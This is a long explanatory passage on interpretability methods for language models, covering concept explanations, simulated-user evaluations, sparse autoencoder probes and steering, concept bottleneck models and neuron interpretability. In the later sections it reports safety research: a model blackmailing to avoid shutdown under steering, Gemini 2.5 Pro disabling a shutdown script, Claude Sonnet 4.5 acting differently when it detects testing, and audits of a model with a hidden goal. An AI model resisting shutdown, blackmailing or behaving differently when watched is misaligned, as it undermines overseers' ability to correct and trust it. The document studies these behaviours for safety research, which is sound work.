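| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

These gains may look large partly because participants could see the explanation while they were predicting. It included each concept's contribution to the classes, so they could often have read the answer from it. They also always did the task without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The ranking of the top methods is uncertain too, because three people answered each of 20 questions per method, and the gap between COCKATIEL and ECO-Concept on beer reviews is one answer out of 60.

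Accuracy and confidence didn't always rise together. On beer reviews, COCKATIEL raised accuracy by 16 points, but the average confidence rating fell from 4.52 to 4.13. The study had no group that saw word attributions, and those attributions might have revealed the answer just as well.

### A language model in the user's place

Running a human study for every method, dataset and model would be slow and expensive. For ConSim, Poché and colleagues had a language model, called the simulator, take the user's place. One of their tasks uses a classifier that reads short biographies and predicts each person's profession. The test has three phases:

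1. In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task and the list of professions. It may also get a global explanation, which lists the most important concepts for each profession. Each concept comes with a few words that activate it strongly, such as "attorney", "lawyers" and "counsel".
2. In the learning phase, it reads 20 biographies with the classifier's predictions. Some prompts also show which concepts contributed to each prediction, and others leave this phase out.
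3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new biographies, with no explanations.

The score is the share of the simulator's predictions that match the classifier's. The classifier got half of the 40 selected texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true profession would score about 50%. To score higher, a simulator must also predict some of the classifier's mistakes.

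Poché and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini in 24,560 settings (an appendix gives 23,360), varying the dataset, classifier, concept method, prompt and random seed, at a total cost of about $7. They ranked the methods by how often each one won pairwise comparisons in matching settings. NMF came first, with SAEs and ICA tied for second. Using the activation's individual entries as concepts ranked next, followed by giving no explanation. PCA and SVD ranked below no explanation. NMF also ranked first in a smaller set of experiments with two Gemini models, though PCA moved slightly above no explanation.

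Counting wins ignores their size, because a lead of one text out of 20 counts as much as a lead of ten. More seriously, explanations made no detectable difference when the simulator could see the real class names. Poché and colleagues suspected that the simulator was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. They had therefore also run versions that replaced names like "surgeon" with labels like "Class_0", and in these the explanations clearly helped.

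### The gains shrink in 2026

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, an overlapping team (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the experiment. They used existing classifiers for six datasets and based each score on 100 predictions instead of 20. They tested concepts with three kinds of prompt, and added word attributions from ten methods and written rationales, in which a small language model justifies each prediction in plain language. The table shows how each kind of explanation changed the scores of four simulators that could see the real class names.

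| Simulator | Concepts | Attributions | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Significant gain with all three prompts | Significant gain | No significant change |
| Gemma 4 12B | Significant gain with two | No significant change | No significant change |
| Phi-4 | Significant gain with all three | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Significant loss with two | Significant loss | Significant loss |

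Where concepts helped, they generally raised the score by only one to three percentage points. LIME ranked first among the attribution methods, but none of the 45 differences between these methods was significant.

Concepts did somewhat better than attributions here, but the prompts weren't equivalent. Every concept prompt included a summary of the important concepts for each class, whereas the attribution prompt only had word scores for the 20 examples. In the 2025 experiments, explanations of individual predictions added nothing once the simulator had the class summaries, so the advantage may come from the summaries. Providing such summaries is a strength of concepts, since word scores are hard to summarise across texts, but the result doesn't show that concepts explain a single prediction better.

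The small gains fit the suspicion that simulators mostly solve the task themselves. With only the task description and class names, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was right on half of the texts, which could contribute at most 0.5 to the score, so the simulators must have matched at least 40% of its mistakes without any information about it. On film reviews, every simulator given the same minimal prompt gave the *true* sentiment more than 90% of the time. Yet with every prompt, they matched the classifier on only 45–53% of these reviews, about what they would score by ignoring it.

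The quality of the concepts often made little difference either. For the dentist class, the SAE's leading concept included words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while SVD's leading concept was about professors and counted against the class. Yet both methods averaged 0.712 on the set of professions that included dentists. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier usually lowered its score.

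The team cautions that these results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. The clearest gains came on emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators could rely less on their own knowledge. All four simulators were small models that answered without reasoning. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, though it might also solve the original task more easily.

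### What hiding the class names rewards

Hiding the class names was supposed to force the simulator to use the explanations. To test this, the 2026 team created a baseline whose explanation is just the name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon". This gives no information about how the classifier works, but it tells the simulator that "Class_0" means surgeon.

When the class names were hidden, the baseline beat every concept method. On average, it beat the SAE, the best of them, by 0.022 and no explanation by 0.138. The SAE therefore beat no explanation by 0.116, and revealing the class names could account for all of that gain. When the real names were visible, the baseline beat no explanation by only 0.002, which was not significant.

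A method may rank high in the 2025 ranking because its top words identify the classes, without helping anyone predict where the classifier goes wrong. Explanations beat no explanation only when the class names were hidden, and a concept described by "attorney" and "lawyers" reveals a hidden class almost as well as the class name does. PCA and SVD may rank low partly because their words are worse clues. Replacing the class names inside the explanations wouldn't fully solve this, since synonyms would also reveal the classes.

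The ranking held up with a reconstruction of the original prompts, new classifiers and a different simulator. SAEs, ICA and Semi-NMF again scored above no explanation, and PCA and SVD were again near the bottom. When the names were visible, the SAE beat each of the five other concept methods by 0.013 to 0.018, and these differences were significant. This is better evidence for SAEs than the hidden-name results, but the advantage is fewer than two texts in a hundred.

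NMF's first-place ranking is less reliable. In 2025, NMF could run on only two of the five classifiers, both modified so that it could. The follow-up replaced it with Semi-NMF, which ranked below the SAE.

The experiments also compared ways of describing concepts. In 2025, lists of the most activating words did better than labels chosen from a set that OpenAI's o1 had proposed. In 2026, such lists did better than labels written by a language model in five of six kinds of prompt. The lists take almost no effort to produce, so it makes sense to show them beside any written label.

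The 2026 team recommends using more of the classifier's mistakes, several simulators, a baseline that reveals the labels, and unfamiliar or difficult tasks. If an explanation is meant for people, it is still better to test it on people. Colin and colleagues estimate that evaluating one method on one task costs about $50, so someone choosing between two or three explanations can afford a small study. Participants shouldn't see explanations during the test, and about half of the test cases should be ones the model gets wrong.

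### Cost and completeness

The human and simulated studies don't settle which kind of explanation helps more, so practical differences matter when choosing between them.

| | Input attribution | TCAV | Concept dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of the model | One per word for occlusion; often 20 to 300 gradient computations for integrated gradients | One per example, then one gradient computation per input in the class | One per text used to fit the dictionary, then about one run and one gradient computation per new text |
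| Data | Usually just the text being explained | Examples with and without the concept | A collection of unlabelled texts |
| Main choices | Method and baseline | Concept, both sets of examples, classifier and layer | Layer, text unit, method, number of concepts, labels and importance score |
| Do the scores add up to the output? | Yes for Shapley values and integrated gradients, after subtracting the baseline's output; not in general for occlusion or LIME | No | With a linear last step, they add up to the output for the *rebuilt* activation, apart from any constant |
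| Does it point to a place in the input? | Yes | No | Yes with token activations; otherwise it takes a second attribution step |

A dictionary can take less computation than input attributions if the user has many texts to explain. For example, a dictionary fitted to 10,000 texts takes 10,000 model runs to set up and about two more for each explanation. Integrated gradients might take 50 gradient computations per text. If each of these counts as a run, the dictionary needs fewer runs in total after a little over 200 texts. This count leaves out the work of fitting and labelling the dictionary, so attribution is still the better choice for a handful of predictions.

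Each additional choice can also change the answer, as the two-number classifier showed for both counterexamples and dictionaries. Attribution can change with its settings too, as "not good" showed, but it usually has fewer settings to check, and checking them takes seconds.

It is useful for scores to add up to the change in the model's output mainly because a gap reveals that something is missing. With integrated gradients, a gap means the calculation needs more steps, whereas with a dictionary it can come from reconstruction error. A correct total doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, since the impossibility theorem applies to methods whose scores add up.

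### Matching the method to the question

Input attribution is well suited to questions about which part of an input mattered, such as which passage a reply depended on or whether a classifier is using an email header it should ignore. Researchers can quickly check the result by removing that part and running the model again. An attribution map can also show people that a model relies on something in the background, as in the husky example, without using any concepts.

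Concept explanations are worth the extra work when the user already knows which parts of the input matter, or when knowing this doesn't answer the question. If the same words seem important for both fear and sadness, another set of word scores is unlikely to explain why a classifier confuses them. Word scores are also unlikely to explain properties such as sarcasm or formality, which may be spread over a whole text. TCAV is suitable when the user already suspects a particular property. Otherwise, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a better choice.

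Explaining an individual mistake may require both a concept explanation, to identify the concept involved, and an input attribution, to find the words that activated it. Users usually need neither to find out what the model would do with a different input, because they can run the model on that input.

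## Using sparse autoencoder features for classification, steering and discovery

Researchers can also judge an SAE by how useful it is for practical tasks, which doesn't require anyone to read an explanation. If its features match the concepts a language model uses, they should help with tasks such as recognising a harmful request or changing what the model writes about. Researchers can compare the SAE with other methods that already do these tasks.

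### Probes built from features

An ordinary linear probe uses every entry of the activation, while an SAE probe uses the codes of only a few features. Researchers hoped that SAE probes would generalize better to unfamiliar text, because an ordinary probe can combine many weak cues, such as formatting, that happen to separate the training examples. A probe limited to a few concepts has fewer such cues.

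In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with standard classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and took the last token's activation at layer 20. For the SAE probes, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained five standard classifiers on the activation itself, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

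With many SAE probes to choose from, one will probably look good on the test data by luck. The researchers therefore measured the gain from adding SAE probes to the existing options. For each task, they used validation data to choose a method and then recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they ended up choosing an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without them.

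They had expected little benefit under such easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these settings.

They then tested eight tasks on text that differed from the training data, where logistic regression often generalised better than the SAE probe. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature was less active on all 15 translations of the phrase than on the English and didn't fire on the French one at all, which its label doesn't indicate.

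Irrelevant features explained only a little of the drop in AUC on unfamiliar text. The researchers used OpenAI's o1 to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for another task, much less than the change of text had lowered it.

Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones on one dataset when they used each feature's highest code across all the tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they too could combine information across tokens, using learned weights, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers repeatedly found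 early results that favoured SAEs, then saw the advantage disappear when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results for a safety task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks, which are text added to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The 3,850 prompts in the harder test came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks. They also included harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as listing synonyms for its key words.

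| Probe | Prompts like the training data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Couldn't fit even the training data | Worse than the ordinary probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the ordinary probe |

Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore discarded some relevant information, as the one-feature SAE did in the two-number classifier.

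The ordinary probe may not do as well on every dataset, since similar probes produced false alarms in the earlier study of distilled models. Smith and colleagues had also used the SAE's features to find and remove misleading cues from the training data, which gave the ordinary probes here some help.

### Objections to the probing tests

Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, he argued, that is a problem for interpretability more broadly, and only weak evidence about whether SAEs divide up activations correctly.

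A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap mattered. A slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs hadn't found the right concept, either because they were poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. The team member added that probing was only one reason the team had lost confidence. Other practical tests had failed, problems such as absorption had emerged, and the few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. Smith and colleagues partly accept Marks's point, writing that they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

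Another reader pointed out that the labels came from people, and the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from theirs. If an SAE found the model's version, a linear probe trained on human labels would score higher, but the SAE feature would better predict what the model will do. The reader suggested using both to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, which would be a fairer test of SAEs as explanations. Both studies scored their probes against the dataset labels, so their results don't show which predicts behaviour better.

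Marks would prefer tests in which a person reads the feature labels and decides which features a classifier may use. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, his team used this approach to remove the influence of gender from a biography classifier, without any data that separated gender from the intended label. But later work found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expects the approach to help when a bias is harder to isolate. Another commenter doubts that such cases would come up often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

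### Adding a feature to the activations

To steer a model with a feature, the software adds the feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αmd

Here d is the direction scaled to length 1, m is typically the feature's highest recorded activation, and α is a strength the user chooses.

Another method, clamping, sets the feature's code to a fixed value c. The software rebuilds the activation with the new code and then adds back the original reconstruction error. If z was the original code,

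h′ = ĥ + (c − z)d + (h − ĥ) = h + (c − z)d

The reconstruction ĥ cancels out, so clamping also just adds a multiple of d to the activation and keeps the information that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

In the two-number classifier, the "intense writing" concept has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a code of 2. Clamping the code to 6 adds four units of the direction:

(2.2, 1.6) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.6, 4.8)

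The joy logit rises from 2.8 to 4.4, but the anger logit rises from 1.0 to 5.0, so the classifier now favours anger. Someone who looked only at the concept's positive effect on joy would have predicted the wrong result.

### Steering compared with prompting

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making a model write about a given concept. They took 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features and steered the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2 at two layers each. They steered the models while giving them ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept.

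A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which gives extra weight to low scores. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using five instructions and tested it on five others.

They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text. These are the average scores:

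| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

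The difference of means, which takes almost no computation, beat the SAE at both detection and steering using 144 examples per concept. Choosing the SAE feature with the same examples made the SAE nearly as good at detection but did not improve its steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but even worse than the SAE at steering, which fits the earlier point that a probe's direction may partly cancel noise.

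The high detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Vocabulary alone was often enough to identify the concept in these computer-generated texts.

The steering comparison also depends on label quality. If Neuronpedia mislabels a feature, steering with it will promote the wrong concept, while the other methods learn the labelled concept from examples or instructions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels account for at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

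In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) looked for better feature labels in the tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired, and looked for tags whose posts had a high share. They also required some evidence that the feature could affect the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of features and tags. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. Dropping the requirement about effects on the output made only a modest difference.

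This shows that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen features can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a common tag, so their result doesn't show that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever concept a user wants. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than in AxBench, which suggests the concepts were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen got results close to AxBench's when they used 100 random features with Neuronpedia labels.

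They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and don't expect it to replace prompting. They see it mainly as a way to check labels. If a feature is labeled "baseball" and strengthening it makes the model write about baseball, the label has passed a test that doesn't depend on the text used to write it.

### Which features steer

A feature that is easy to label isn't necessarily good for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They found a rank correlation of 0.298 between label scores and steering performance. This means that the SAE with better label scores also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was clearest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features, and absent among those with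 more than 500.

The researchers then selected features by strengthening each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token rose or fell. The table compares this measure with the output score, an earlier measure of whether strengthening a feature promotes the tokens associated with it.

| Selection of features | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
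| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These scores use AxBench's scale. The 52.52% improvement over the output score that the paper reports is the difference between the two methods' average percentage gains over no selection. Dividing the new method's scores in the table by the output score's results gives improvements of 13% to 41%. The researchers also tried several groups of features and kept the one that steered best for each SAE, which may have raised the new method's scores. Among the selected features, the correlation between label scores and steering was 0.08 and not statistically significant.

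In its May 2026 research update, Anthropic suggested looking at which later features a feature affects. Two transcoder features in one of its models fired on the word "green", promoted green-related words and came from similar layers. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the other had no effect. That second feature was mainly connected to features for writing colours as computer codes. When the researchers asked about the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

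The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the passages that activated each feature. Adding the words that each feature promoted lowered the score to 0.446, and adding the connections lowered it further to 0.355. Anthropic presents this as preliminary, and ten groups is a very small test. The first score is still striking because labels are usually based on activating passages, which were barely better than guessing here.

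In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 results for Claude 3 Sonnet using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. In the original work, clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum had changed the model's advice for reaching a nearby grocery store from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Ronge and colleagues could also find features and steer with them, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. The coffee feature in the title may respond partly to spelling, like the "buff" feature described earlier.

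Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude, so their findings apply to Anthropic's SAEs only if different models learn similar features. The findings are more directly relevant to people using public SAEs. Before relying on a steering result, it makes sense to repeat the experiment at several strengths and on unrelated prompts, and to compare steering with putting an instruction in the prompt.

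### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

Each comparison so far began with a concept that someone had already named, so people could collect examples for a probe or write an instruction without needing an unsupervised method. The better argument for SAEs is that they can suggest concepts before anyone knows what to test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery but recommends building a dataset when there is already something clear to study.

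One use of SAE features is to compare two collections of text. The user runs both through a language model, ranks the SAE's features by the difference in their average codes, and reads the passages that activate the top ones. Each feature suggests a hypothesis about how the collections differ, which the user can check in the text. The collections don't have to come from the model the SAE was trained on, so a small open model can help examine training data for a larger one.

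Sparse autoencoder features helped Smith and colleagues find a problem in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They aren't sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared texts by people with texts by ChatGPT. One sparse autoencoder feature separated them with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers made the same discovery with an ordinary probe, which was most active on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text.

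They also examined CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to detect bad grammar often fired on sentences labelled as grammatical, many of which did contain errors. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on them. Their overall accuracy was about the same, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

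Existing labels make this kind of search quick, but they can mislead. A user who searched the labels for "Italy" would have missed the feature that best identified places in Italy (AUC 0.989), because its automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

Smith and colleagues also say SAEs are promising for generating hypotheses about labelled text collections. In the discussion of their post, one of the researchers compared SAEs to clustering methods, which can suggest patterns without revealing a model's "true" concepts. The researcher said it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's activations nor a lot of compute for training.

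Auditing a model with a hidden objective is a more demanding test. Researchers fine-tuned a model to pursue a secret goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists extracting the goal among the successes of SAEs. However, Marks, whose team ran the exercise, says semantic search, which finds text by meaning, was also a good baseline. He concluded that understanding the training data without interpretability methods was easier than his team had realised. SAEs may be more useful to an auditor who can examine the model but not its training data.

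An auditor also has to find out whether a suspicious feature affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic examined several features related to desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. One feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. Of these features, only that one made the model attempt blackmail when strengthened. The result helps identify which feature to monitor, but it doesn't show that the model would attempt blackmail without steering.

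### How DeepMind's team changed its programme

After the probing results, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. In December 2025, it announced that it had also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems it considers important for making advanced AI safe.

The team now judges progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for such problems. One example is discovering a model's hidden goal. The team says it spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing what a lower error would make possible. It thinks it would have learned more and sooner from practical tests.

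It also recommends trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the researchers read its written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

Simple methods can also use a model's activations. Anthropic's safety tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model could often detect that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The DeepMind team notes that SAEs did no better than the steering vector here, despite all the work that had gone into them.

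One commenter objected that choosing projects by their expected benefits discourages fundamental discoveries, because nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. The team agrees that part of the field should do open-ended research, but thinks that too many researchers already prefer it. It advises researchers to set a time limit on exploration and then check whether the findings help with a real task. It remains interested in SAEs for tasks such as finding evidence that a model is scheming.

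## Alternatives to a dictionary fitted after training

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations of a model that has already been trained. The reconstruction loses some information, and someone has to name the features afterwards. Developers can at least partly avoid both problems by training a model to use named concepts from the start. For an existing model, researchers can study its neurons directly or train a second language model to describe its activations in English.

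### What can leak through a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that in the original design, the first part of the model scores named concepts and the second part is linear, so the prediction is a weighted sum of those scores. Training requires concept labels as well as class labels, because it minimises one loss for the concepts and another for the class. The concept labels give each score a name, so a user who notices a wrong score can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

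The names are misleading if the scores also carry information about something else, a problem called leakage. Suppose a bottleneck for the joy classifier has only two concepts, "formal" and "polite", and every training text is either both or neither. These labels contain no information about joy, but the prediction loss rewards the first part of the model for hiding some in the exact values:

| Text | "Formal" score | "Polite" score | 20 × (formal − polite) |
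|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and polite, joyful | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Formal and polite, not joyful | 0.8 | 0.9 | −2 |
| Neither, joyful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Neither, not joyful | 0.1 | 0.2 | −2 |

Every concept score is correct if a score above 0.5 counts as "present", and the last column works perfectly as a joy logit. But someone reading the weights would conclude that the model associates joy with formality and rudeness. If a user "corrected" the first text's politeness score from 0.8 to 1, its joy logit would drop from 2 to −2.

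Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 exposes this leak, because every logit becomes 0, so developers can check for such leaks by comparing a bottleneck's accuracy before and after rounding. They can also train the first part on the concept labels alone, which removes the reward for hiding information, though the second part can still use accidental patterns in the scores. Both rounding and separate training lower accuracy whenever the list of concepts omits something the task requires.

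In 2024, Ismail and colleagues extended concept bottlenecks to generative models. Because no list of concepts could include everything a language model needs to predict the next word, they added an "unknown" channel for whatever the named concepts miss. An extra loss encourages the unknown directions to be perpendicular to the named ones, so that the two channels hold different information.

### Steerling-8B

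Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, used a similar design for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model it described in an August 2026 paper. The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, also led the 2018 sanity checks on saliency maps.

Guide Labs first needed concept labels for its training text. Its labelling system, Atlas, extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. The company then trained a model to label passages with these concepts and ran it on over a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. Most of the labels therefore come from a model, and they apply to passages rather than single words.

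Just before the unembedding matrix, Steerling-8B's activation is the sum of a part built from known concepts, a part built from unknown concepts and a remainder. The last step is linear, so each token's logit splits the same way:

logit = w · h_known + w · h_unknown + w · h_rest

where w is the token's column in the unembedding matrix. In the two-number classifier, w is (2, −1) for joy. Suppose "intense writing" is the only named concept and contributes (1.2, 1.6) to the activation (2.2, 1.6), while the unknown part contributes (0.7, 0) and the remainder (0.3, 0). The joy logit of 2.8 is then exactly 0.8 + 1.4 + 0.6.

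Steerling-8B's split of the logit is exact, but the named concept accounts for only 29% of the total. Any dictionary gives an equally exact split at this layer if its reconstruction error counts as a term. Steerling-8B differs in that training pushed its named parts to match their labels while the model learned to predict text. A user needs to know how large the known part is to judge how much of an answer the names explain. The split covers only the final step, so it doesn't show how earlier layers detected a concept. Leakage also remains possible, because a concept's strength can vary for reasons its name doesn't cover.

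Steerling-8B also attributes its output to input tokens. It is a masked diffusion model, trained to restore tokens hidden at random, with the share of hidden tokens varying from none to all. Its training inputs therefore already use a mask to mark missing information, which largely solves the problem of choosing a baseline for occlusion.

Its third kind of attribution is to training data. A user can find the concepts behind an unwanted answer, retrieve similar training documents, and weaken a concept without retraining the model. This could save a lot of searching. But a similar document didn't necessarily cause the answer, and the only direct way to find out is to retrain the model without it.

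Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The models also differ in data and design, so this comparison doesn't isolate how interpretability affects performance. A better test is the company's series of smaller models, trained with and without concepts across a thousandfold range of compute. Adding concepts slightly reduced how efficiently performance scaled, by an amount that stayed fixed as the models grew. The concept module takes up 4% of the parameters at this scale.

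Larger models in the series also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. These results are encouraging, but they come from the seller's own measures and from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The approach also can't help explain a model that somebody else trained.

### The return to neurons

The superposition hypothesis gave researchers a reason to expect that individual neurons would be hard to interpret, and two measurements from 2023 seemed to confirm it. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

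Nick Cammarata started that project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that the field misread its main evidence. One famous example was a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car detector seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought this stored "car" for later neurons to recover. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

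He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars, instead of unrelated things. If lack of space forced networks to mix concepts arbitrarily, we would expect neurons in the smaller versions to combine more unrelated things.

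Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually starts responding to related triggers. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last triggers would call the neuron polysemantic.

For language models, he gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B. The neurons in recent models usually multiply two readings of the block's input x:

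neuron = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and g and u are learned directions. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can have a strong positive or a strong negative value. Cammarata examines these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% aren't yet understood.

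The neurons have changed less than the rise from 1.7% to 90% suggests, because the tools and the standard changed too. Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages.

### How well short descriptions predict a neuron

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends a token to only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Cammarata is also an author of the paper, so it isn't independent support for his essay.

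| Test | Result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks on every run | Loss rises by 2.9% | The remaining activations may still be too many to read |
| Use the description to tell which passages activate the neuron | 95% accuracy | The counterexamples were random text |
| Replace a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description | Repairs 73% of the damage from ablation, as a share of what could be repaired | How well the description predicts weak activations |
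| Write text from the description | Activates the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens | Whether the description omits other triggers |

The second result is the least convincing because, as the "can't" example showed, a label that is much too broad can score 98.5% against random passages. The first result is more informative, but if a token had 10,000 neurons available in one layer, removing the weakest 92.2% would still leave 780. SAEs typically use 10 to 150 features, although they also leave a reconstruction error. The third result is the strongest because it tests whether the description captures the activity that the rest of the model depends on.

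Tigges and colleagues tested whether neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they have more than one function. They traced which earlier neurons activated a given neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado". They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but found that the number of modes was usually small enough to list.

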